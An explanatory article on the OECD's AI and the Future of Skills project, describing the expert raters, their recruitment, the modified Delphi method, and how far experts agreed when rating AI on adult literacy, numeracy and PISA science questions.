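# The experts behind the OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project: who rated AI, how they were recruited and how far they agreed

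## Who the experts are and how they were asked to judge AI

AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS) is a project of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of mostly wealthy countries. It measures what artificial intelligence can do and compares the results with human skills. Stuart Elliott leads it at the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI), with a team of analysts that has included Nóra Révai, Mila Staneva, Abel Baret, Margarita Kalamova and Sam Mitchell. CERI ran a pilot study in 2016 and launched the project in 2019. In the early years the team relied mainly on expert opinion, asking computer scientists whether the AI of the day could answer questions from tests written for people.

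The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page opens with the questions of which human capabilities will stay too difficult for AI and robotics over the next few decades, and what education would let most people develop some of them. The intended readers are officials who know little about AI. In *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, Staneva compares the measures the team wanted to figures such as economic growth or the unemployment rate, which a non-specialist can follow from year to year. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, wrote of a "PISA for AI", after the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, in his foreword to *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021). The German labour ministry helped to pay for the work.

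Computer science already had plenty of direct measures of AI, which are results from testing the systems themselves, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the project's methods in its second volume, explain why the team did not start with these measures. Most benchmarks covered one narrow task, and nobody had combined them into broad areas that a ministry could use. The benchmarks also did not cover some skills that matter for people, and many allowed no comparison with human performance.

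Economists had already asked experts to judge what AI could do. In a well-known 2017 study, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had AI researchers label 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on one-line descriptions of the tasks. The first chapter of the OECD volume criticises research of this kind for using vague task descriptions and for leaving out who the experts were and how the researchers chose them. A test question is much more definite, because an expert can see exactly what information it contains and what the answer requires. The OECD also knows how well adults do on it.

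### The raters and the advisers

A group of 10 to 15 specialists, the core experts, worked with the team repeatedly. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) gives the clearest evidence of who did the rating in its acknowledgements. For that study, experts rated AI on literacy and numeracy questions from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) in 2021 and 2022. Fifteen people took part. Fourteen are computer scientists: Anthony Cohn, José Hernández-Orallo, Ernest Davis, Kenneth Forbus, Yvette Graham, Chandra Bhagavatula, Pradeep Dasigi, Daniel Hendrycks, Jerry Hobbs, Aviv Keren, Rik Koncel-Kedziorski, Vasile Rus, Jim Spohrer and Michael Witbrock. The other, Arthur Graesser, is a cognitive psychologist who has spent much of his career on computer tutors.

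The OECD thanks a second group only for joining the discussions. It includes two more psychologists, Patrick Kyllonen and Lucy Cheke, and the economist Frank Levy, a co-author of the 2003 paper that began the economists' task-by-task approach to automation. So the reading and mathematics ratings are the opinions of computer scientists and one psychologist. For the later exercises, the OECD acknowledgements to Volume 2 list more than sixty people alphabetically as having rated or given advice, without showing who did which.

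| Person | Field | Rated PIAAC questions, 2021–22 | Other work for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernest Davis | Computer science, common-sense reasoning | Yes | Chapter on human tests as measures of AI |
| Kenneth Forbus | Computer science and cognitive science | Yes | Chapter on revolutions in AI; standing adviser |
| Yvette Graham | Computer science, language processing | Yes | Chapter on testing language systems; combined measure of language ability |
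| Arthur Graesser | Cognitive psychology | Yes | Chapter on comparing AI with people |
| Patrick Kyllonen | Psychology of cognitive abilities | No, joined discussions | Chapter on ability taxonomies; standing adviser |
| Lucy Cheke | Psychology of animals and children | No, joined discussions | Co-wrote chapter on common-sense skills; standing adviser |
| Phillip Ackerman | Psychology of abilities and skills | No | Chapter on ability testing; helped to present the job tasks |
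| Britta Rüschoff | Occupational psychology, vocational testing | No | Chapter on German vocational exams; helped to present the job tasks |
| Gene Rowe and Fergus Bolger | Expert knowledge elicitation | No | Co-wrote the methods chapter |

The "standing advisers" in the table belonged to a small group that the team called its "Critical Friends", as did Hernández-Orallo. Three of the five members, including Michael Schoenstein, did not rate the PIAAC questions. The other two, Forbus and Hernández-Orallo, both advised on the exercise and rated the questions.

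Hernández-Orallo works at the Universitat Politècnica de València and at two research centres in Cambridge. He studies how to measure intelligence in machines, animals and people on common terms. In 2012 he and David Dowe published the paper "IQ tests are not for machines, yet", and his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds* set out a general theory. Zhou and colleagues (2026) drew on that book for ADeLe, a method that starts from a fixed, moderate number of basic capabilities and is described in the *ADELE technical blog*. For AIFS, Hernández-Orallo advised the team, wrote a chapter of Volume 1, rated test questions and worked with Cohn on benchmarks. The OECD's technical report on the AI Capability Indicators, the scales that the project published in 2025, names him in its acknowledgements as one of the indicators' authors.

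Cohn is a professor at the University of Leeds with a fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. He is best known for work on how computers can represent and reason about space. He too wrote a chapter of Volume 1, rated test questions and helped to write the 2025 indicators. His largest separate job was a framework for sorting AI competitions and benchmarks. The OECD approached him and then, according to slides by Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), "invited and funded" the work. In the published version, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo describe 18 features of such tests and have four raters apply them to a sample of 36 tests. The two men and Cheke also helped to write *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science*.

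### Invitations, a workshop and eighteen chapters

The team began recruiting in 2019–20 by identifying and interviewing specialists in several disciplines. Staneva says the aim was to cover all the relevant kinds of expertise, but doesn't say how many interviews the team held or what criteria it used to choose people. HumRRO, an American research organisation, says the project invited two of its psychologists, David Dorsey and Scott Oppler, because they knew the taxonomies of work skills and the related tests. The project also drew on input from the US National Academies and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies. The team seems to have recruited by reputation, which is a reasonable way to find knowledgeable people but tells little about what a whole field thinks. It did not try a larger and more systematic search until 2022.

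The invited experts met online on 5 and 6 October 2020. The team asked each psychologist to present a taxonomy of skills from their own branch, describe the tests for those skills and supply real test questions. It asked the computer scientists how their field evaluates its systems. Papers from the meeting became the 18 expert chapters of Volume 1, which opens and closes with an OECD chapter. Their topics include neuropsychological tests for children, the "collective intelligence" of teams and the practical exams of German technicians. The team had hoped the meeting would produce one comprehensive taxonomy and a matching set of tests, but Elliott writes in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities* that the participants persuaded it to combine several approaches.

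Much of the persuading concerned the pilot's central idea, that we can learn something about a machine from a test for humans. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Davis points out that test designers want to tell people apart, so they don't check for skills that nearly everyone has. A program may lack exactly those skills. For example, it could answer a school exam question about the particles in a melting block of iron but be unable to say whether one can fold a watermelon. Davis adds that people and programs find different things difficult, that programs can fail after a change of format no human would notice, and that their rare errors can be wild. When a person does well on a test, we can be fairly confident that the person has the skill, but Davis calls the same conclusion about an AI system "altogether unreliable".

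Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, gives six reasons against using the tests directly. Psychologists have validated them on people, and a score may not mean the same thing for a machine. Many AI systems are components that have no body and don't exist as independent agents. A statement that "AI" can do two things often referred to two systems that each did one of them. Developers can build a system for a particular test. Machines also have abilities that human tests don't measure. And they use different resources, including human labour that the final score doesn't reflect. In his own field, using such tests had led to programs that were good at IQ questions and could do nothing else. He wanted evaluators to ask which abilities a system has, and he offered a list of 14, from memory to navigation, that he had drawn up with the philosopher Karina Vold.

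Ackerman, a psychologist, reaches a similar conclusion. He calls mainstream human ability testing "fundamentally mismatched" with the question of whether a machine can replace a person, because psychologists developed it to predict how individuals differ in learning and at work. He prefers occupational tests that examine both knowledge and hands-on procedure.

Tests designed for machines are not obviously safer. Cohn points out in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* that developers may optimise for published criteria and neglect more general ability. He describes the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. Davis had helped design it so that a program would need common sense to answer. No system got past the first round of a competition in 2016. Within a few years language models were scoring around 90% on one version, but specialists did not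 believe the models had acquired common sense and asked for a harder test. Cohn's suggested remedies include unseen questions and several conflicting criteria that nobody could optimise for at once.

All four arguments relate to an assumption of psychological testing that Staneva singles out, namely that a high score on one task reflects an underlying ability that carries over to others. A machine's high score does not imply such an ability. This objection is serious, but an expert can still correctly say that a system could answer a given set of questions. It is harder to conclude from those questions that "AI can read as well as most adults", which is the conclusion a ministry cares about. Some of the supporting examples are also dated. Davis and Hernández-Orallo were writing about the systems of 2020 and 2021, and a single general-purpose model now does many jobs that then needed separate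 programs. The worry about small changes in a question does not depend on separate programs in the same way.

Hernández-Orallo nevertheless wrote that, until researchers had built better tests, asking experts to assess AI through questionnaires or scoring guides was "a pragmatic alternative", and he then became one of the experts.

### From a two-day meeting to the modified Delphi method

Expert knowledge elicitation is the structured collection and combination of specialists' judgements. Baret and colleagues distinguish behavioural aggregation, in which experts talk until they agree, from mathematical aggregation, in which they answer separately and the organisers average their answers. Discussion lets experts defer to whoever knows most about a point, but it also invites groupthink and overconfidence. Averaging avoids the social pressure but ignores differences in knowledge, unless the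 organisers give better experts more weight. A chapter Rowe and Bolger co-wrote for the OECD cites their 2015 work to point out that valid weights are hard to obtain and that experts may resent them.

The 2016 pilot took a largely behavioural approach. Computer scientists met face to face for two days to discuss the PIAAC questions with a facilitator, and rated each one Yes, No or Maybe. They also had to decide what "current" AI meant when no finished product existed for a task, and agreed to imagine a development team with one year and a million dollars to adapt existing techniques. Problems like that need discussion, but the meeting was expensive, limited how many people could attend, and left them little time to think alone about 113 questions.

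In March 2021 the team consulted elicitation specialists, and it then moved to a compromise. The Delphi method, in its classic form, has experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, shows them a summary of the group's answers and asks them to answer again, for as many rounds as it takes to reach consensus. They need never meet. The AIFS version, the modified Delphi method, went as follows:

1. Each expert received instructions and rated the questions alone in an online survey, adding reasons or references.
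2. The team analysed the ratings and gave the group feedback on the results.
3. The experts met online for three hours to discuss the results, explain their reasoning and share recent research.
4. The team invited them to go back to the survey and revise their ratings.

The meeting was the main departure from the classic method. The team added it because the questions spanned several specialisms and no one could know every relevant system. If only one person had read the paper that settled a point, they could tell the rest of the group about it, which an anonymous summary of ratings would not do.

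In the fourth step, the experts could change their ratings, but none did, and the team eventually dropped the offer. Baret and colleagues do not think this shows that the experts' opinions were settled. Experts often said during the meeting how they would now answer differently, so returning to the survey may have seemed redundant. They had also already worked through a long list of questions, and the team did not think it practical to press busy people for a second round.

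The modified Delphi method's published ratings all record what the experts thought before they talked to one another. They are in effect the results of a one-round survey in which each expert counted equally. Anything the group learned in discussion appears only in the OECD staff's written accounts of the meetings. Those accounts sometimes describe more agreement than the ratings show, and the reader then has to trust the staff's summary of what people said.

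### Counting agreement

The project's basic rule was a simple majority, so it counted AI as able to solve a question if more than half of the experts who gave a definite answer said yes. The team also tried a stricter threshold of two-thirds. Either rule gives a clear result, but the result doesn't show how many experts disagreed or abstained. Ten votes to none and six to four both count as a simple majority. Because "don't know" answers are not counted, a group of eleven in which five people abstain can settle a question by four votes to two.

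The spread of expert averages is one measure of how far the experts differ. It is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the experts' individual average ratings over all the questions. If three experts judge that AI can answer 50%, 70% and 90% of a test, the spread is 20 points by the usual formula for a sample. A large spread means that some experts were much more optimistic than others. A small spread does not always mean that they agreed. If two experts each say yes to half the questions, but to opposite halves, their averages are identical and the spread is zero, though they disagree about every question.

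Kappa works question by question, and it corrects for luck. Two people who answered at random would still agree some of the time, so the formula subtracts that expected agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each say yes half the time, by chance they would both say yes to a quarter of the questions and both say no to another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. If they agree on 6 of 10 questions, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 60% agreement here is only a little better than chance. Baret and colleagues report that kappa was generally low in the project's studies.

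Two raters can get a low kappa even when they agree on most questions. If both say yes to 90% of the questions, chance agreement is 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so a pair who agree on 8 questions out of 10 get a kappa slightly below zero. This can easily happen with a test that most experts think AI can pass, so kappa needs to be read alongside the share of yes answers.

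## Reading and mathematics questions, 2016 to 2022

Computer scientists rated PIAAC questions for the OECD in three rounds. Eleven took part in May 2016 and eleven in December 2021, six of them in both rounds. In September 2022, four specialists in AI mathematical reasoning rated only the numeracy questions. The test has 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions, which the OECD grades from below Level 1 to Level 5. An easy literacy question requires finding one fact in a short text, while a hard one may require inferences from several long texts that contain misleading information. The numeracy questions concern everyday matters such as budgets and travel, and many depend on a table, map, graph or picture.

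In 2016 the experts answered Yes, No or Maybe. Staneva reports that some chose Maybe because they did not know, and others to mean a hesitant yes. The 2021 survey therefore asked how confident the expert was that AI could carry out the task, and offered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% and "Don't know". To compare the rounds, the staff counted 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes, and left out all other answers. The 2016 figures below are the staff's later recalculation under the majority rule. The OECD's *Assessment of computer capabilities to answer questions*, which gives the pilot's results, combined the ratings in several other ways.

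### One year and a million dollars

In 2021 the OECD kept the pilot's instruction to imagine a development team with one year and USD 1 million. The team would receive detailed information about the types of question and could use only techniques already described in the literature. The experts had to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

Experts objected to the budget for opposite reasons. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* records that the optimists thought more than USD 10 million would pay for a system that mastered the literacy test. The pessimists said that a general system for such tasks needed major advances in language processing, so the budget was irrelevant. Some experts also found USD 1 million unrealistic compared with commercial AI projects. Another complaint was that some questions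 require clicking on the right answer or highlighting a passage, which a program might fail to do even if it could work out the answer.

For September 2022, the OECD replaced the fixed sum with an effort the size of a major commercial project and let the experts assume a convenient format for each question. These changes addressed the optimists' complaint but could do little about the pessimists' doubt that the necessary techniques existed.

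### Literacy rose from 55% to 80%

The AI columns in this table give the share of questions that a majority of the experts thought AI could answer. The last column gives the share that an average adult would be expected to get right.

| Difficulty | Literacy questions | AI, 2016 | AI, 2021 | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Level 2 | 15 | 71% | 93% | 68% |
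| Level 3 | 23 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| Level 4 and above | 12 | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| All questions | 57 | 55% | 80% | 50% |

The OECD concluded that AI could potentially outperform 90% of adults in literacy. That figure includes the 35% of adults at Level 3, roughly the level at which the experts rated AI, so "match or outperform" would be more accurate. The AI and adult columns also measure different things. The adult figures are chances of a correct answer, but AI gets full credit for a question even if six experts said yes and four said no.

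Among the six people who rated AI in both rounds, the average rating rose from 48% to 85%, a larger increase than in the full groups. The OECD calls the increase in the experts' average ratings significant, with p-values of 0.08 for the full groups and 0.05 for the six. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. These values match one-sided tests, which check only for a rise. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, and neither result would then meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

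The rise in the experts' ratings is still believable. Between the two rounds, researchers introduced large pre-trained language models such as BERT and GPT, and scores on reading benchmarks climbed quickly. These scores are weaker support than they seem because, as Baret and colleagues explain, the experts tended to base their ratings on the benchmark results they knew. But the scores do suggest that the ratings reflected real improvement in AI.

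### Why numeracy appeared to fall

Under the same majority rule, the share of numeracy questions that AI was rated able to answer fell from 80% in 2016 to 66% in the follow-up, which pooled the ratings from 2021 and 2022. The drop was largest on the harder questions. Staneva reports drops of 16 percentage points at Level 3 and 35 at Level 4 and above, while the earlier OECD report gives 19 for Level 3. Nobody involved believed that AI had become worse at mathematics, and the OECD calls the decline implausible.

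Much of it came from very close votes. The majority on a numeracy question averaged 62% of the experts who gave a definite answer, or about eight votes to five, down from 74% in 2016. The experts reached a two-thirds majority on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, compared with 48 of the 57 literacy questions, and a single vote often settled the result. Only six questions are at Level 4 or above, and one of them produced no majority, so the published 40% means two questions out of five. If one more had gone the other way, the figure would have changed by 20 points.

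The votes were close because the experts had split into camps. Staneva counts five people in the 2021 round who rated AI negatively on almost all the numeracy questions and four who rated it mostly positively. The earlier report gives varying counts, with four against four among the first 11 raters and either five against four or five against five among all 15. By any of these counts, most of the experts were near either end of the scale. Hernández-Orallo and Cohn were in opposite camps. The OECD's chart of numeracy averages ranks the 15 experts from lowest to highest, with Hernández-Orallo fourth and Cohn fourteenth.

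The OECD gives the exact share of yes answers for each of the six people who took part in both rounds, counting only the numeracy questions to which the person gave a definite answer.

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Arthur Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

Four of the six became more optimistic, Hobbs's rating hardly changed, and Rus's fell. The mean of the six rose from 58% to 67%, and without Rus it rose from 56% to 80%. Under the majority rule, the six experts' result for Level 3 questions rose from 54% to 93%. The direction of the change depends on whose ratings one counts. The five people who left after 2016 had all been at least as optimistic about numeracy as Forbus was that year, and three of the five who replaced them gave ratings near the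 bottom of the scale.

Close votes explain only part of the fall. When the staff averaged all the ratings instead of counting majorities, numeracy still fell, though by less on the harder questions. The change of experts probably explains some of the rest. Some also comes from what the experts thought they were rating. Rus, the clearest case, told the group that he had assumed a much more general system in 2021 than in 2016.

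### The salesperson's logbook

One Level 2 numeracy question shows a logbook in which a salesperson records the miles travelled on each work trip. The test-taker has to work out how much she should be reimbursed for the last trip by multiplying the miles by a rate per mile and adding a fixed daily amount for other expenses. The experts were sharply divided on this question, even though the arithmetic is trivial.

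One group gave high ratings, arguing that a general question-answering system could answer this question if developers trained it further on many similar tables. The other group accepted that this might work for the logbook, but the same system also had to deal with maps, graphs and pictures. Building and combining solutions for every type of question would take far more effort. They doubted that such a system was possible at the time, so they gave a low rating even to a question they thought a specialised program could answer.

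The experts were told to imagine one system for the whole test. This should have ruled out the first approach, but one optimist proposed training a separate program for each type of question, with a classifier to recognise the type and pass the question to the right program. This is formally one system, but it would be "brittle", failing after small changes to the questions. An expert in the middle of the range preferred to engineer separate components for language, images, analogy and problem solving. Some of the low raters had in mind a single multimodal model, able to handle both text and images and trained on many kinds of task at once. Such models were still in development in 2021, which explains these experts' low ratings.

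The underlying issue was whether the system also had to answer similar questions that were not in the test. A person who can work out the salesperson's expenses can also work out a plumber's, and the test designers rely on this. The instruction did not say whether the experts should expect this of AI. Hernández-Orallo's low ratings fit his view that evaluators should look for abilities instead of success on particular tests, but the OECD does not report his reasons for them.

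The experts had a milder version of the same dispute over literacy. Some thought "shallow" processing, such as finding the passage whose wording is most like the question, was enough for certain questions. Others thought the test as a whole required a system to interpret meaning. The group divided evenly on several literacy questions with graphs. But most of the literacy test is text, and the experts knew of benchmarks that resembled it, so the choice between a narrow and a general system affected the ratings less.

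In numeracy, the experts rated AI slightly lower on the questions people find easiest (67%) than on those at Level 2 (75%). One easy question asks how many bottles there are in a picture. Adults can do this without trouble, but the experts gave it their lowest rating because the packaging hides many of the bottles. They doubted AI's ability to interpret the picture, so the rating is weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

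### A different split in 2022

The OECD tried to remove the ambiguity before the four specialists started work. It gave them a description of the skills PIAAC is meant to measure, with nine sample questions of varying difficulty. It also asked them to describe a single system for the whole numeracy test and then rate how well that system would do on each question.

The specialists found these instructions clear and had no trouble with the variety of the questions, but their ratings still diverged. One was very negative, two were in the middle, and the fourth was mostly positive according to the 2023 report, although Staneva describes it as "mostly negative". This time they disagreed about how to treat the year of preparation. Research on mathematical reasoning had sped up since 2021, with a new benchmark called MATH and language models, such as Google's Minerva, adapted to quantitative problems.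 The three higher raters thought a project started in September 2022 would succeed in less than twelve months, so they rated AI as it would be at the end of the project. The lowest rater judged existing techniques, which could not yet pass the test, though he agreed that they probably would within a year.

Once AI was advancing this fast, the one-year allowance meant that experts had to forecast its abilities instead of rating its current ones. The staff concluded that future instructions should use shorter periods.

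They also concluded that neither the new instructions nor the change of expertise had much effect on the group's ratings, because the four specialists' majority results were close to those of the original 11. This is hard to establish from the comparison, because the people, the instructions and the technology had all changed at once, and effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

### How uncertain the averages are

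The spread of expert averages for numeracy was 22.3 points in 2016, 35.1 in 2021 and 24.0 in 2022. For literacy, Staneva gives only a range of 14.5 to 17.3 points, which also covers the later science ratings. The yes-or-no averages in the table of six experts are so far apart that the 35.1 figure probably comes from a calculation that left the 25% and 75% answers unchanged.

If the 11 raters of 2021 had been a random sample of AI researchers, the standard error of their group average would be the spread divided by the square root of their number:

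35.1 / √11 ≈ 10.6 points

The usual 95% interval would then extend about 24 points either side of the average. A group average of 55%, for example, would be compatible with an average anywhere from 31% to 79% among researchers in general. The same calculation for 2022 gives a standard error of 24.0 / √4 = 12 points, so the later average was no more precise, although the raters were closer together. Four people are also too few to show that disagreement declined, because a spread of 24 could easily come from a population whose true spread was still 35.

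Even these margins are too narrow. The formula assumes that the raters were drawn independently from a defined population, but there was no list of AI researchers from which the OECD could draw a sample. Other computer scientists and social scientists had recommended the members of the pilot group, and the pilot group recommended most of the newcomers of 2021. People who recommend one another may share opinions, in which case adding more of them reduces the error by less than the formula implies. The formula also treats disagreement as random error around one true answer, but the experts were partly answering different questions. If one group gives ratings near 0% and another gives ratings near 100%, an average of 55% matches almost no one's opinion.

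The experts were unusually certain about the numeracy questions in 2021. At least a fifth of them gave uncertain answers on only 18% of the questions, compared with 39% to 54% in the other exercises that used education tests. The OECD suggests that there was little research on such problems in 2016, which left experts hesitant but made it easier for them to agree. By 2021 each expert had more evidence to rely on, but not always the same evidence.

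The OECD's reports give no kappa values for these rounds, but the size of the majorities allows a rough estimate for numeracy. When 62% of raters are on one side of a question, two raters picked at random agree about 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). Chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa must have been close to zero. Ratings of the numeracy questions depended much more on the expert than on the question.

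### Did the experts really agree?

Staneva describes the experience as "quantitative disagreement, qualitative agreement". On this reading, both camps believed that developers could solve the test with a collection of narrow programs but could not yet build an AI with general mathematical ability. They gave different numbers because they had different systems in mind.

The ratings offer some support for this. Several experts said yes to nearly every question or no to nearly every question, as one would expect if each had made a single decision about what kind of system to rate. If they had disagreed about particular techniques, such as reading tables, they should have split over the questions with tables and agreed about many of the others. Rus's explanation also fits, since he lowered his ratings while the technology improved.

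Michael Witbrock gave the lowest average ratings in both literacy and numeracy, and Yvette Graham gave the highest in both. It is unclear from the ratings whether this is because each of them interpreted the two tests consistently or just because one is more hopeful about AI than the other.

The experts also agreed on fairly little. Someone could accept that narrow programs are feasible and general ability is not, and still have no idea whether a single system could have passed this test in December 2021, which was the survey question. Nobody revised a rating, so the evidence for agreement is what people said in front of their colleagues.

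The OECD could easily have tested this directly by asking each expert for two separate ratings per question, one for a specialised program and one for a general system. If Staneva is right, the experts would have nearly agreed on both. The 2022 round came closest to this by specifying one system for the whole test, but the ratings still had a spread of 24 points. The staff attributed this to a second misunderstanding, about the year of preparation. They may well be right, since the lowest rater's comments support them. But their explanation is somewhat suspect, because it needs a new misunderstanding each time the last one is removed. The fairest conclusion is that different interpretations caused a large part of the disagreement in 2021, and that nobody knows how much would have remained without them.

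### The forecast for 2026

The 11 experts of 2021 also predicted how AI would perform on each question in 2026. Under the majority rule, the result was 100% for both literacy and numeracy. The rule can produce that result even if no single expert expected a perfect score. The four specialists each gave one rating for the numeracy test as a whole, and their result was also 100%.

In 2016, three members of the pilot group, Davis, Forbus and Graesser, made their own forecasts for 2026. By majority, they expected AI to answer 91% of the literacy questions at Level 3 and 80% of those at Level 4 and above. For numeracy, they expected 86% and 40% at the same levels.

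No one seems to have published results for a recent model on the PIAAC questions themselves. The closest direct evidence is in the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023), which gave PISA questions to two versions of GPT, the models behind ChatGPT. Both did better than the average student in reading and science, and their mathematics was improving rapidly. Staneva also cites a 2023 study by Frieder and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 did well on undergraduate mathematics but often failed at graduate level. Both levels are far harder than PIAAC numeracy.

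Models have improved greatly since then, and the multimodal systems that the pessimists of 2021 considered unfinished are now standard. The forecast has very probably come true for reading and arithmetic. If a current model still got some of the 113 questions wrong, they would most likely be ones that depend on a picture, like the one with the half-hidden bottles.

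## Science questions and the attempt to recruit more experts, 2022

The numeracy result had changed direction depending on which few people the OECD counted, so the team had good reason to ask whether its core experts were typical. In 2022 it had 12 of them rate a new set of questions and put the same questions to computer scientists new to the project. Staneva's *Overview* dates the larger survey to June 2022. The team wanted to learn how much time, staff and money a larger group would require, and whether its results would be more robust than those of a small one.

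The 20 questions came from the PISA science test, and the OECD had already made them all public. They cover topics such as nutrition, disease control and climate change. Some are multiple choice and others need a written answer. The OECD grades their difficulty from Level 1 to Level 6. An easy question may need only a simple scientific fact, a medium one may call for a prediction or an explanation, and a hard one may require the student to work out which hypothesis a study was designed to test. A few include a graph, table or picture, but most of the test is text, so for AI it was more like the literacy questions than the numeracy questions.

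Both groups followed the newer instructions, describing a single system for the whole test before rating it on each question. The 12 core experts received the questions in advance and followed the modified Delphi method. The newcomers saw nothing beforehand, had a month to complete the survey and did not contact one another. They gave their confidence on a continuous scale from 0% to 100%, while the core experts chose from a few fixed values.

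Staneva presents the exercise as a comparison between the behavioural approach, which includes discussion, and the mathematical approach, which doesn't. The published numbers aren't really a test of this, because the core experts' ratings also date from before their discussion. The study instead compared two groups of people who prepared and answered somewhat differently.

### From 170 names to 18 completed surveys

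To find new experts, the team asked its core experts for recommendations and searched conference attendance lists and the web pages of laboratories and other organisations. This produced a list of 170 experienced researchers, 111 men and 59 women, in 19 countries. Baret and colleagues give the numbers at each stage of recruitment.

| Group | Approached | Replied | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by a core expert | 119 | 34 | 13 |
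| Found by the team | 51 | 10 | 5 |
| Graduate students | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| Total | 189 | 63 | 33 |

The students' row is less impressive than it looks, because the 19 students are only those who came forward. The team reached them through core experts and a form posted on university forums, and nobody knows how many others saw the form.

The team approached the experienced researchers in two steps, because people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. It first sent a short e-mail describing the project, naming any core expert who had recommended the researcher, and asking whether they were interested. Only those who said yes got a second e-mail with the details of the survey and the reward.

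Core experts had recommended 70% of the people on the list and 77% of the experienced researchers who replied. Baret and colleagues take the second figure as a sign of how important referrals are, but there is little sign that a recommendation made anyone more willing to complete the survey. Recommended researchers replied somewhat more often than the others (29% against 20%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Of those approached, 11% of the recommended researchers finished the survey, compared with 10% of the others.

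### What the money did

The team randomly divided the 44 experienced researchers who had replied into four groups of 11. It offered one group EUR 800, another co-authorship of a future report, another both rewards, and the last group nothing. The students were not part of this trial, and the team offered each of them EUR 250.

Baret and colleagues write that the group offered both money and co-authorship had the highest completion rate. More than half of the group offered only money finished the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of the group offered only co-authorship. The rate was also low in the group offered nothing. Each group had 11 people, so at least six finished in the money-only group and at least seven in the group offered both. Since 18 people finished altogether, at least 13 of the 22 offered money completed the survey, and at most five of the 22 not offered money did.

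If money had made no difference, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the effect of money is probably real. The trial is far too small to show whether co-authorship helped, either alone or combined with money.

In the survey, however, participants gave interest in the assessment and its questions as their strongest motive and co-authorship as their weakest. Some may not have wanted to say that they did it for the money. But their answers are also compatible with the trial's result, because everyone in the trial had already replied to an e-mail asking whether they were interested. Interest led them to reply, and the EUR 800 then seems to have determined who found the time. The survey also covered only those who finished. Most people who dropped out told the team they were doing so, usually citing a lack of time or of interest in the survey.

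Trials like this are rare, so even a small one is useful. Heinzel, Weaver and Briggs (2025) write in *Incentivizing Responses in International Organization Elite Surveys* that much of what researchers know about persuading elites to answer surveys comes from anecdotes.

For fairness, the team gave all respondents both the money and the co-authorship once they had finished. Even if the students received only their EUR 250, the payments would have totalled EUR 18,150 (18 × 800 + 15 × 250) for one set of ratings on 20 questions.

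Payment was less likely to attract researchers in industry. Baret and colleagues report that these researchers often felt uncomfortable about taking part because of business secrecy, and suggest that larger payments might be needed. A larger fee would probably not solve the problem, since it does not release anyone from a confidentiality agreement. The absence of industry researchers mattered in 2022 because companies were building the strongest language models and their staff knew of results that nobody else had seen.

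### Who the newcomers were

Because the experts were promised co-authorship, the author list shows who took part. The chapter on the education tests has 39 authors, two of whom work for the OECD. Twelve of the other 37 list Hernández-Orallo's university, the Universitat Politècnica de València, as their affiliation.

The author list is probably close to the list of respondents. Four of the 37 authors (Dasigi, Hendrycks, Keren and Koncel-Kedziorski) had rated PIAAC questions for the project. That leaves 33, the same as the number of newcomers who finished the survey, and the OECD thanks all 33 among the people who took part in the assessments or gave advice. If they are the respondents, 16 of the 33 newcomers came from the universities of three core experts. Twelve were from one of these universities, three were from Northwestern, where Forbus teaches, and one was from Auckland, where Witbrock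 works.

Some of the links come from joint work, not only from a shared employer. Wout Schellaert, one of the Valencia authors, wrote the *Science* article on evaluation results with Hernández-Orallo, Cohn and Cheke. Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, had drawn up the list of 14 abilities with Hernández-Orallo. The invitations went to 19 countries, but the 33 authors work in seven, and 26 of them are in Spain or the United States. None of the 33 lists a company as an affiliation.

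So the newcomers were strangers to the project team, but many of them were not strangers to the core experts. This weakens the main statistical argument for a large group, which is that individual errors cancel out. If the opinions of any two raters have a correlation of r, then n raters tell us as much about the average opinion in the field as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

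If r is only 0.1, 12 raters are equivalent to about 5.7 independent ones and 33 to about 7.9, and adding more raters can never bring that figure above 10. Even a weak tendency to think alike therefore removes most of the benefit of nearly tripling the group. The OECD has not published an estimate of r, and the correlation would be higher within a research group than between continents.

Referral can also narrow the range of opinion, because researchers tend to recommend people whose work they know and respect, and may not think of someone with a very different idea of what AI can do. Bolger (2018), in *The Selection of Experts for (Probabilistic) Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, warns that people may count as experts among their peers because they appear to follow the profession's accepted practices, which doesn't guarantee knowledge or skill. Bolger, who co-wrote the OECD's methods chapter,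 recommends profiling the expertise required and then screening candidates with a questionnaire. The OECD aimed to cover the relevant fields, including language processing, computer vision and reasoning, and to include women and people from different countries. These aims influenced who was invited more than who accepted.

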